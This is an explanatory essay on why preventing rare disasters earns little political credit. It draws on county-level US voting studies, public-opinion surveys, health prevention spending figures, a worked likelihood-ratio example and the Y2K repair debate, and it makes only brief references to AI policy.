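# Why preventing rare disasters earns little credit, and what this means for governing advanced AI

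## What does it mean to say that prevention goes unrewarded?

In disaster policy, prevention means anything people do before a disaster to make it less likely or less harmful. Writers on politics, public health and risk have long suspected that prevention earns less reward than rescue and rebuilding, because a prevented disaster leaves no victims to thank anyone. They suspect this most strongly of rare disasters, which are so unlikely in any one year that most terms of office pass without one. An official who guards against such a disaster will usually have left the job before anyone can tell whether the effort was worthwhile.

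The best-known illustration is a thought experiment in the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book about rare events with extreme effects. Taleb imagines a legislator whose law requires a locked, bulletproof door in every airliner's cockpit from 10 September 2001. The doors are expensive for the struggling airlines and unpopular with crews, but they prevent the next day's attacks. The legislator gets no statue, his obituary doesn't mention the law, and the public "might well boot him out of office" for squandering money. Taleb is more certain that the legislator will die thinking he did nothing useful, without even private satisfaction. By contrast, Richard Grasso, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, received a huge bonus after the real attacks, although by Taleb's account he only had to ring the opening bell on television. Taleb concludes that everybody knows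 prevention matters more than treatment, "but few reward acts of prevention".

Taleb's story is persuasive because he tells readers that the cockpit doors prevented an attack, which nobody in the story can know. The voters in his imagined 2001 see an expensive rule and no attack, and they would see the same if no hijackers had ever existed. The example therefore explains how prevention could go uncredited, but it doesn't show how often that happens or whether the voters judged badly given what they knew.

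Taleb's point entered writing on AI risk through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a survey of psychological experiments written for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky quotes a 2005 text in which Taleb calls prevention "a silent and thankless activity". Taleb argues there that a precaution's cost is easy to calculate but its result is much harder to establish, because a period without accidents may mean that the precaution worked or that no accident would have happened anyway. Assessments of job performance therefore tend to favour visible heroism.

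The chapter covers catastrophes in general and has little on AI. But Yudkowsky wrote it as one of a pair, and the other is about AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). He announced both drafts in June 2006 in a message titled *Two draft papers*, sent to several mailing lists, including one on artificial general intelligence. He also cautioned that critics should show that their opponents have the facts wrong before diagnosing their psychology. That caution applies here because a precaution isn't good merely because prevention is thankless.

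### The vocabulary

In a house with a fireplace, prevention is everything the owner does before a fire breaks out, such as having the chimney swept every autumn. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, divide prevention into mitigation and preparedness. Mitigation is a lasting change that reduces the damage, such as a fire door at the foot of the stairs. Preparedness is readiness to act, such as having a smoke alarm and a practised escape route. Relief comes after the fire, such as a neighbour's spare bed or the rebuilding of the kitchen. In medicine, the equivalent of relief is treatment.

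Credit is any reward that somebody gives a person or organization for what they did, whether in votes, promotion, budget, money or reputation. The tenant who smothers a pan fire and gets a month's free rent has received credit. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the preventive measure, and nobody ever observes it. For a swept chimney, it is the same winter in the same house with the soot still in the chimney.

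Usage varies between authors. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), a much-cited study of American elections, uses "preparedness" to mean all prevention, including building flood-control works and protecting beaches from erosion.

### Three claims that people run together

The complaint that prevention goes unrewarded usually combines three claims: that governments and other organizations spend too little on prevention, that those who prevent disasters get no credit, and that the missing credit causes the low spending. Any of these could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

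Prevention gets too little money if moving one more dollar to it from relief would do more good, and too much if the move would do less good. Prevention can therefore be overfunded even where relief spending is ten times larger. The return on the next dollar of prevention may be well below the average return on past dollars, because a sensible agency builds its most useful levee first. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of prevention saved about fifteen dollars of damage, but they still write that the best balance between prevention and relief is difficult to state.

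To show that people who prevent disasters get no credit, a researcher has to compare what happened to them with what happened to similar people who did not prevent disasters, and specify whose credit is at issue. Even a clear result leaves the reason open. Voters may dislike prevention, or they may like it but never hear of it or vote on other issues. Gilens and colleagues argue, against earlier work, that a politician's failure to gain votes from prevention does not prove that the public opposes it, since news coverage follows disasters and relief arrives while the cameras are there. Conversely, a survey in which people approve of prevention does not show that anyone is rewarded for it, because respondents may not vote on that opinion.

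The causal claim is the hardest to support. Healy and Malhotra state that voters' habits distort officials' incentives and that the government underinvests in prevention as a result. A direct test would find places where credit for prevention rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the danger, and check whether spending on prevention rose or fell with it. Without such a test, officials' own accounts of their motives are some help. Healy and Malhotra interviewed two officials at the Oakland office of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The interviews suggested that the agency's focus had moved towards relief partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had attacked failures to help victims. This is evidence that blame influences an agency's priorities, but it comes from one regional office and concerns blame for bad relief rather than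 a lack of credit for good prevention.

The credit officials expect also matters, because they act on it. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which American state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Legislators who believe this could neglect prevention because they don't expect voters to reward it, even though voters would.

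### How large the spending gap is

Gilens and colleagues report that the US federal government spends between two and fifteen dollars on disaster relief for every dollar it spends on prevention. Healy and Malhotra found a ratio close to the upper end for 1985 to 2004, when relief averaged $3.05 billion a year and prevention $195 million, in 2008 prices, or a little under sixteen to one. The ratio varied widely over those years. The table gives Healy and Malhotra's figures for spending per head over the three fiscal years before each presidential election, counting grants to fire departments as prevention. The ratios in the last column are calculated from those figures.

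| Election | Relief per head | Prevention per head | Relief per $1 of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $3.50 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.02 | $7.10 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.22 | $31 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.75 | $20 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $3.55 | $19 |

Most of the change came from relief, which grew about sevenfold between the 1988 and 2000 elections while prevention stayed below two dollars a head. The government also covered a larger share of the damage, paying 11 cents of relief for every dollar of damage before the 1988 election and 59 cents before the 2004 election. The last row depends heavily on what counts as prevention, because most of the fire grants were a response to terrorism. Without those grants, prevention falls to 53 cents a head and the ratio rises to almost 130. A range such as "two to fifteen" is therefore best read as variation across years and definitions,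 not as a margin of error around one true figure.

Budget tables also omit some spending on both relief and prevention. Healy and Malhotra leave out disaster loans, which came to $1.81 billion a year. A federal budget also excludes what the law requires private parties to buy. Taleb's cockpit doors would hardly appear in it, since the airlines pay for them. Wherever governments use regulation to prevent disasters, comparisons of public spending understate prevention.

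Health spending shows a similar imbalance. Prevention took 3% of health spending across the mostly rich member countries of the OECD in 2023, about the same share as ten years before, according to the *Executive summary* of the OECD's 2025 health report. The EU average was 3.3% in 2024, up from 2.93% in 2015, and national shares ranged from 1.14% in Romania to 4.83% in the Netherlands. These figures come from the OECD's *Health at a Glance: Europe* (2026), as reported by the Cypriot newspaper Philenews in *Προτελευταία στην ΕΕ η Κύπρος στις δαπάνες πρόληψης*. The shares may be somewhat too low, but the European share is still small, at close to 4%, once hidden items are added, according to *La contabilidad sanitaria europea 'oculta' parte de su inversión real en salud* (2026) in the Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica.

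The pandemic came in between. EU Reporter's *Preventive health care expenditure* (2025) gives the EU share as 2.9% in 2019, 6.1% in 2021 and 5.5% in 2022. The share doubled in two years and has since lost most of the gain. Spending can evidently rise quickly, but much of this money went on measures against a disease that was already spreading, so the episode is a poor example of foresight.

None of this settles whether 3% is too little. The OECD bases its argument on many preventive interventions being highly cost-effective. That is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns particular interventions, not the whole prevention budget. An earlier OECD study, *How much do OECD countries spend on prevention?*, treats how best to divide the money as an open question. A low share also isn't evidence that prevention goes uncredited. *The hidden fragility of preventive health spending* (Picci, 2025)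 finds that as countries grow richer, their spending on treatment rises faster than their spending on prevention, and that poorer countries tend to give prevention a larger share. Prevention's share could fall in a country that kept all its vaccination clinics open, simply because its hospitals had become more expensive. And most of this money goes to preventing common illnesses, where epidemiologists can count the cases avoided, which isn't possible for rare disasters.

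### Three similar ideas

The preparedness paradox is the tendency of onlookers to conclude afterward, sometimes wrongly, that preparing for a disaster was unnecessary because the disaster didn't happen. For example, people who live behind a levee see years without floods and come to think the land is safe. Yudkowsky cites research from the 1970s in which dams and levees made floods rarer, people then took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose.

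During the COVID-19 pandemic many people called this the "prevention paradox", a name already used for something else. In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. Suppose that 90,000 people each have a 1% chance of falling ill and 10,000 people each have a 5% chance. The large group produces 900 cases and the small one 500. Rose's paradox is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, but it does affect who gets credit. A programme that halves the risk in the large group spares 450 people, or one in every 200, but no one can tell which, and the other 199 get no benefit to be grateful for.

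A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that fails because people acted on it. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be destroyed, they mend their ways, and the city survives. The Ninevites knew why they had been spared, so there was no preparedness paradox. The levee is the reverse case, because it creates a false sense of safety without any forecast. Self-defeating prophecies and the preparedness paradox often occur together, as with the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. When they do, the forecaster loses credit along with the people who prevented the disaster.

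### Who could give credit

Taleb's legislator depends on voters, but most people who prevent disasters answer to superiors, who control promotion and budgets. A superior can judge the work directly, from inspection records and drills, without waiting for a disaster. Peers can do the same and often understand the work better, but they can mainly offer reputation.

Investors tend to judge managers by results, which are misleading when losses are rare. Yudkowsky describes a financial instrument that has a 98% chance of earning $10 each round and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses an average of $10.20 a round, yet has a 62% chance of going 24 rounds without a loss. If each round lasts three months, that is six years in which the manager who refused the instrument looks worse than the one who bought it. Yudkowsky also repeats Taleb's real example of a trader who went six years without a bad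 quarter, made almost $80 million, and then lost $300 million all at once.

Courts encourage prevention mainly by penalising those who neglect it. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, which Yudkowsky also reports, people judged a city that had decided not to hire a watcher for a drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, and an explicit instruction to disregard hindsight made no real difference (56%). This hindsight bias favours prevention, since a city that expects to be judged this way has good reason to hire the watcher. But the city's reward is only that it avoids being sued, and the threat of a lawsuit works only where somebody is left to sue and the defendant can pay.

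Voters are in a weaker position to judge the work than any of these. They seldom see it, and their one vote must also cover taxes, schools and everything else a government does. But they decide who holds office, and researchers can compare election returns with public spending county by county.

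## Do voters reward prevention?

Retrospective voting means judging politicians by what happened while they were in office. Most research on it concerns the economy, where voters tend to keep governments in good times and remove them in bad ones. That pattern is hard to interpret because an economy grows or shrinks for many reasons besides the government. Voters' responses to disasters are easier to interpret because no president causes a hurricane, so researchers can separate the response to the storm from the response to what the government spent before and after it. Healy and Malhotra did this for the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

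### Votes and spending, county by county

Healy and Malhotra matched federal spending records to election results across the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report its votes by county. For each county and election, they recorded the vote share of the president's party and federal spending per person on relief and on prevention over the previous three years. They converted the spending figures to logarithms so that a few counties with very large payments wouldn't dominate the results.

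Counties that receive a lot of disaster money differ from other counties in many ways. To account for this, the model uses fixed effects, which adjust for everything constant about a county (such as a coastline or a long Republican tradition) and everything that affected the whole country in a given election (such as a recession). It also adjusts for disaster damage and the county's vote four years earlier. The estimates therefore come from changes within counties. They show whether, when a county received more money than usual, the president's party did better there than expected from its past record and the national swing.

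Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The same increase in prevention spending had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows the effect of this increase for each kind of spending, calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

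| Kind of spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| All prevention | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.1 |
| Relief as direct payments | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Relief for shared purposes | −0.1 | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| Prevention as direct payments | −0.2 | −1.9 to 1.5 |
| Prevention for shared purposes | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 |

The estimate for prevention spending as a whole is precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief, so noisy data alone don't explain the finding of no effect. But voters had very little prevention spending to notice. Excluding the fire grants, federal prevention spending never averaged more than $1.59 per person over the three years before any of these elections, so an increase to $10 is far beyond what most counties experienced.

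Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments, such as payments to farmers for lost crops (see the lower rows of the table). Presidents gained nothing measurable from grants to clear debris, which serve a shared purpose, even though that work happens after the disaster and in full view. So whether voters reward spending may have little to do with whether it comes before or after a disaster. They may ignore a levee, like debris clearance, because nobody receives it personally.

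It is unclear whether voters would reward spending on prevention that they receive personally, such as a grant to raise a house above flood level. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters don't seem to value prevention in any form. But only 0.4% of prevention money went to individuals, and the estimated effect of that money on votes ranges from a heavy loss to a gain larger than the one for relief.

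It is also unclear how much of the relief effect is gratitude. Relief went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party, with each extra percentage point of the previous vote bringing roughly 1.8% more relief. Adjusting for the previous vote removes much of this bias, but some would remain if the administration could also foresee which counties were shifting toward its party. Prevention spending showed no such tilt, as one would expect if politicians expect relief, but not prevention, to win votes.

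In Germany, relief produced a much larger gain. The Elbe flooded in August 2002, a few weeks before a federal election, and the government responded with a large aid programme. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the response raised the governing party's vote share by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009. They treated the case as an upper bound on what a targeted benefit can earn, yet the gain was gone within seven years, much less time than a levee lasts.

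Relief spending does not always win votes either. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government paid more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters had formed their opinions from early coverage of the bungled rescue before the money arrived.

### What a dollar of prevention saved

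If prevention had achieved nothing, voters would have been right to ignore it, so Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage it prevented. They compared the damage in each county with prevention spending there over the previous two election cycles, using the same county and year adjustments. They also adjusted for earlier damage. Counties that have just had a disaster tend to get more prevention money, and tend to have less damage in the next few years because the last few were unusually bad. Without the adjustment, that return to normal would look like an effect of prevention.

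They estimate that a 1% increase in prevention spending reduced later damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so that reduction comes to $49.4 million. Prevention spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase is $6.7 million. By this estimate, each additional dollar spent on prevention saved $7.37 in damage within a single cycle.

A levee keeps working after that, but its protection weakens as it ages, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assume 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, which compound to 26% and 17% over a four-year cycle. Each cycle's saving is then worth about 68% of the one before. The savings start at about $5.00, fall to $3.40 and then $2.30, and eventually add up to about $15.

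The fifteen-to-one figure is now widely cited, but it is less precise than it looks. The standard error of the 0.105% estimate implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 saved in one cycle for each dollar spent, and so about $3 to $27 in all. Prevention very probably paid for itself, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether it saved three times its cost or twenty-five times. The damage records cover only property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit.

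Healy and Malhotra use the fifteen-to-one return to estimate how much the country loses because voters are indifferent to prevention. Spending one more dollar per person on prevention in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off. They estimate that the government would have spent that extra dollar if voters had rewarded prevention about one-eighth as much as relief. The calculation assumes that new projects would work as well as past ones, which they think is unlikely.

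### Five explanations for the missing votes

Healy and Malhotra suggest five reasons why voters might reward relief and not prevention, and their data bear on four. One, which they call collectiveness, is that people prefer private payments to public goods. Their separate results for direct payments and for spending on shared purposes support this explanation, at least for relief.

Another explanation is that voters can't tell which administration to thank, because a flood wall may take longer to build than a president stays in office. To test this, Healy and Malhotra looked separately at projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which made up about 45% of prevention spending. Voters didn't reward those either, which counts against this explanation. The result is weaker evidence against a related one, that people may appreciate a flood wall only when a flood comes,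 which could be 15 years after the wall is finished.

Despite the title of their article, *Myopic Voters*, Healy and Malhotra infer that voters weren't shortsighted in the sense of responding only to recent spending. Their results were much the same whether they counted spending over three years or only in the last year before each election. However, voters can remember the past well and still care little about benefits ten years ahead, which this test can't detect. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found some evidence of this in *Ready When the Big One Comes*. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the most patient respondents gave preparation about $2 million more than the least patient did. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

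Voters may also not notice prevention, which gets less news coverage than relief. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters respond to projects above a certain size and found no such threshold. But size is a poor measure of publicity, and they had no data on news coverage. Their only evidence on well-publicised prevention comes from Project Impact, a late-1990s scheme in which FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. Their caution is justified, because the gain is more than twice what they estimate for a rise in relief from $1 to $10 per person, and such small grants probably did not produce all of it.

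The remaining explanation, which Healy and Malhotra do not test, is that voters cannot see what would have happened without prevention. This is hardly a problem for relief, since a farmer can easily work out what the year would have been like without the payment.

### What people say when someone asks them

Healy and Malhotra found that prevention won no extra votes and concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens and colleagues doubt that election results can show what voters want, so they asked people directly.

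Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the reverse. Clear majorities of Republicans, of Trump voters and of people with little trust in the federal government chose prevention. Support was about five percentage points lower in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from attention. The researchers also asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending before mentioning either option. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief, so the idea of prevention didn't come from the questionnaire.

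People who prefer prevention may not vote for a politician who spends more on it. Gilens and colleagues also described an imaginary governor who was running for re-election. Each respondent considered four records in turn: the governor had increased spending on prevention, had not increased spending on prevention, had increased spending on relief, or had not increased spending on relief. The governor had paid for every increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Respondents chose one of four answers, from definitely voting against the governor (scored 0) to definitely voting for the governor (scored 1).

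Increasing prevention raised the average score by 0.129, compared with 0.039 for relief. Moving up one answer is worth a third of a point, so the effect of prevention is equivalent to about four in ten respondents doing so. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. The advantage of prevention was just as clear when Gilens and colleagues used only the first record each person saw, so it didn't come from people comparing the four records.

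These effects are large, and the survey's design helps to explain them. In the published questionnaire, the questions about governors come after nineteen arguments, nine for prevention and ten for relief. One argument is that, according to some experts, each dollar spent on prevention saves $15, which is Healy and Malhotra's estimate. Few real voters read such a list just before they vote. The respondents also weren't a random sample. A survey company recruited them to fill quotas, and Gilens and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the country by age, education, income and party. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as an unusual interest in public policy among people who volunteer for surveys.

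Gilens and colleagues also tested whether people would still support prevention after reading the case for relief. Half the respondents read only the arguments for prevention before saying whether they agreed with putting prevention first. The other half read the arguments for both sides before answering. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 in the first group and 0.72 in the second. For relief, the same procedure gave averages of 0.61 and 0.55. Opposing arguments therefore reduced support for both positions by similar, modest amounts, and prevention still had more support than relief.

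The two scores are harder to reconcile with each other. Everyone eventually answered both questions, and a person who agrees strongly that prevention should come before relief ought to disagree strongly that relief should come before prevention. If respondents were consistent, the two scores would add up to 1. They add up to more than 1.3, so some people must have agreed with both statements. They may have been agreeing with whatever the survey said, in which case the raw levels of support are too high. Or they may have changed their minds after reading the second list, in which case the opposing arguments were more persuasive than the small drops suggest. Both explanations leave a gap in favour of prevention, but they suggest that many people hold that preference weakly.

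People give different answers when researchers ask in other ways. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, the median respondent gave 48% of the $100 million to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino take this to mean that the public prefers to spend less than half on prevention. Gilens and colleagues see it as strong support, because 48% is far above the share that prevention actually receives. That share was around 3% from 1985 to 2010, according to federal figures that Bechtel and Mannino cite, with relief receiving about thirty times as much as prevention. Both readings are fair, but we would also expect a nearly even split from people who have no firm view and are dividing money between two worthy causes.

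Gilens and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, people who learned what their state spent on disasters wanted about six times as much for both prevention and relief, which would leave the ratio between the two roughly unchanged. Across the surveys, people want more prevention than they get, but the results differ on how much relief they would give up for it.

People also respond weakly to the costs and benefits of prevention. Bechtel and Mannino asked whether respondents would vote for a dam that would save $20 million whenever the river flooded, which it did about once every ten years. Different versions of the question put the dam's cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was 6.8 out of 10 at the lowest price and 6.3 at the highest. A dam that lasts for decades is good value at either price, but a sevenfold difference in cost changed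 average support by only about half a point. In a separate experiment, they told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount respondents allocated to preparation by only about $5 million, from $44 million.

### What people do when they vote on prevention directly

Gilens and colleagues anticipated the objection that people might say they support prevention but not vote for it, so they looked for cases where voters had decided on it directly. In a national database they found twelve state ballot measures on natural disasters between 1990 and 2022, excluding broader packages on water or infrastructure. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and nine (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all such proposals from 1990 to 2016. When other spending or tax proposals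 were on the same ballot, 71% of the disaster measures passed, compared with 65% of the others.

With eleven cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the comparison shows only that prevention does about as well as other proposals. The category is also broad, and at least two of the measures that passed could pay for relief. Missouri's measure in 2000 created a reserve fund for emergencies, and Louisiana's in 2020 let the state draw on its savings to meet costs from federally declared disasters. Clearer cases of prevention include $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey and about $800 million for flood projects in Texas, where almost 78% voted in favour.

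The largest was California's Proposition 1E in 2006, which authorised about $4 billion of borrowing, mostly for levees. It won 64% of the vote, close to the 60% that a poll had found two weeks earlier. Healy and Malhotra note that its supporters appealed to the memory of Katrina in their ballot argument, and that it won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for the Central Valley, far to the north.

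So voters will sometimes pay for prevention, even when it protects other people. But voters choose a policy in a ballot measure, and no official needs to get credit for the result. A voter could support Proposition 1E and vote against every legislator who put it on the ballot.

### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

The county results and the surveys can both be right. Healy and Malhotra measure whether prevention changed votes, given what voters knew at the time, while Gilens and colleagues measure whether people say it would change their vote once they have been told the governor's record. If most voters never find out who paid for a levee, they can want levees and still give nobody credit for them. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation and claim only that voters reward prevention more than relief when both are equally visible.

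Missing information probably explains part of the difference, but the governor experiment also left out every other issue. The governor has no party and no record on crime or schools, so respondents had little else to go on. Telling some of them to imagine they had voted for this governor last time raised the score by only 0.041, about a third of the effect of prevention. Past loyalty matters far more in real elections, and in the county data the previous vote is by far the best predictor of the next one. A well-informed voter might approve of a governor's flood defences but still choose a candidate because of taxes.

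The weak result for relief is another reason to be cautious about treating the surveys as a guide to real elections. Relief wins real votes, at least when it comes as direct payments, but the surveys found almost no reward for it. This is probably because respondents judged relief as taxpayers who would pay for other people's losses, while the county returns include the votes of people who received the money. If so, the survey answers mostly reflect views about good policy and could differ from the county returns, which mostly reflect recipients' gratitude, even among voters who knew the incumbent's full record.

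The county method can also miss credit for prevention because it adjusts for everything that affected the whole country in a given election. It can detect a reward only if voters near the project respond more than voters elsewhere. Suppose that protecting Florida from hurricanes raises a president's support as much in Ohio and every other state as it does in Florida. The model would then treat the increase as part of the national swing. Gilens and colleagues believe that support for prevention comes mainly from concern for the country as a whole, and the Los Angeles vote for distant levees fits that view. If they are right, the county returns could miss much of whatever credit presidents receive. Nobody has measured how much credit that might be.

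A little evidence from real elections suggests that voters judge officials on how well they prepared. Gilens and colleagues describe research by Kevin Arceneaux and Robert Stein on a large American city that flooded shortly before it elected a mayor. Most residents had a view on whether government policy had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were linked to opposition to the sitting mayor. But the flood had just drawn attention to preparation, and there is little evidence from times without a recent disaster. Healy and Malhotra also studied Senate elections and again found that prevention had an effect close to zero, though the estimates were too imprecise for a firm conclusion. They found that governors gained nothing from federal spending on either disaster relief or prevention.

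A better test would be to tell randomly chosen real voters what their representative had done about prevention, then compare their votes with those of other voters. Election campaigns sometimes give voters this information, though not at random, when candidates fight over a preventive law, as in the 2026 US races involving legislators who wrote AI laws. Even fully informed voters might not reward prevention. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have argued that voters may resist it because they fear that officials will misuse the money. Respondents surveyed by Gilens and colleagues rated that argument between a fair and a good reason to prefer relief, and less persuasive than several others.

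### What politicians believe about voters

In the study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, state legislators misjudged their constituents. Gilens and colleagues report that the legislators also gave more weight to public support for relief than to public support for prevention. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and Jack Lucas found that Canadian local politicians who thought voters could look beyond the short term were more willing to back long-term investment. The influence could run in either direction, since politicians who like long-term projects may persuade themselves that voters do too.

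If legislators expect no credit for prevention, they have little reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and can't reward it, so the next election seems to confirm the legislators' expectation. Gilens and colleagues think legislators are making a mistake that better information could correct. But legislators who want to be re-elected care more about votes than opinions, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that those who are wrong about what their constituents want may still judge quite accurately what they will reward.

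All of this evidence concerns credit for spending. Respondents were told that the imaginary governor had spent money on prevention, but not whether a disaster had come or whether the money had made any difference. Real voters who want to reward success, not just effort, have to judge whether a disaster that didn't happen would have happened without the spending.

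## How can anyone tell that a disaster was averted?

Suppose a country faces a disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A preventive measure cuts that chance to 0.5%, which saves $500 million a year on average. A government introduces the measure and then serves a four-year term.

Without the measure, the chance of four years with no disaster is 0.99 to the fourth power, or 96.1%. With it, the chance is 0.995 to the fourth power, or 98.0%. Voters will almost certainly see a quiet term either way. The second chance divided by the first, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, shows how strong a quiet term is as evidence that the measure works. Here it is only 1.02. A voter who starts out thinking the measure is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be 50.5% sure that it works after a quiet term.

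The evidence grows as the quiet years add up, but very slowly.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance without the measure | Chance with the measure | Likelihood ratio | How sure the voter should be that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 98.0% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 1.66 | 62% |
| 218 | 11.2% | 33.5% | 3.0 | 75% |

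The ratio takes about 218 quiet years to reach 3 to 1. Even if the measure works, the country has only about a one-in-three chance of going that long without a disaster. In any given year, a disaster is twice as likely without the measure as with it, so a single disaster would cancel about 138 quiet years of evidence in the measure's favour. Even if a measure removed the risk entirely, the ratio would take 109 years to reach 3 to 1.

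So the record alone can't show who prevented a disaster or that a measure was useless. Better evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of what the measure fixed or the experience of places that went without it. The Y2K computer problem produced plenty of both, but people still disagree about whether a disaster was averted.

### Y2K: the fault and the bill

Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits to save expensive storage, and the habit continued after storage became cheaper. A program that stores 2000 as "00" sorts it before 1999 and gets ages and expiry checks wrong. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story that Marks and Spencer's stock system once rejected a delivery of tinned meat as nearly 90 years old because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Some personal computers would also reset their clocks to 1980, and some programmers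 had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Software faults were common, but this one could make many systems fail at the same time.

American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, according to a Commerce Department estimate in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. Worldwide estimates are much rougher. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort, favoured $200 billion in an interview for *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), from the Office of International Information Programs, while others put the figure as high as $500 or $600 billion.

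The date passed without serious disruption, although many things went wrong. Thomas lists reports of fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns, 800 slot machines that stopped working at a Delaware racetrack, and a New York video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for a hundred-year rental. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the most serious case on his list, which was discovered only later, software used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some were told they didn't need further tests when they should have been offered them.

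### The case that repair worked

The best evidence that the repairs mattered comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward before the date and watched what happened. These tests are about as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without the repairs. When Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks needed for payroll stopped. When a Swedish utility did the same in 1998, its reactor's computers couldn't recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

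Thomas, who reports both tests, ran Deloitte's Y2K services internationally for several years, so he is well informed but has a stake in the answer. People also tend to retell the dramatic tests. He quotes figures from Kraft that are more useful because they cover everything the company checked. Of the 832 industrial controllers it tested, about 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault that would have mattered in 2000. Kraft regarded every controller as critical to food safety, so three faults may have justified the search. But the figures also suggest that most equipment was never in danger.

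Forecasts of chip failures also fell. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside machinery) to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered that prediction to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. The danger to large financial and payroll systems had not shrunk similarly. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped.

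### The case that much of it was unnecessary

The economist John Quiggin was one of the few public sceptics in Australia before 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare didn't suffer the failures experts had predicted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and surveys suggested that many of America's 23 million small businesses weren't ready. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have protected a few critical systems and repaired the rest only if they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

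Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of failures to come during 1999, as programs began to handle later dates. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. The argument is sound against a general collapse but weaker against isolated disasters. If critical failures occur at random, a year with none is still compatible with an underlying average of up to about three. If those three were 35% of the expected total, as in Gartner's forecast, another five or six would be expected later.

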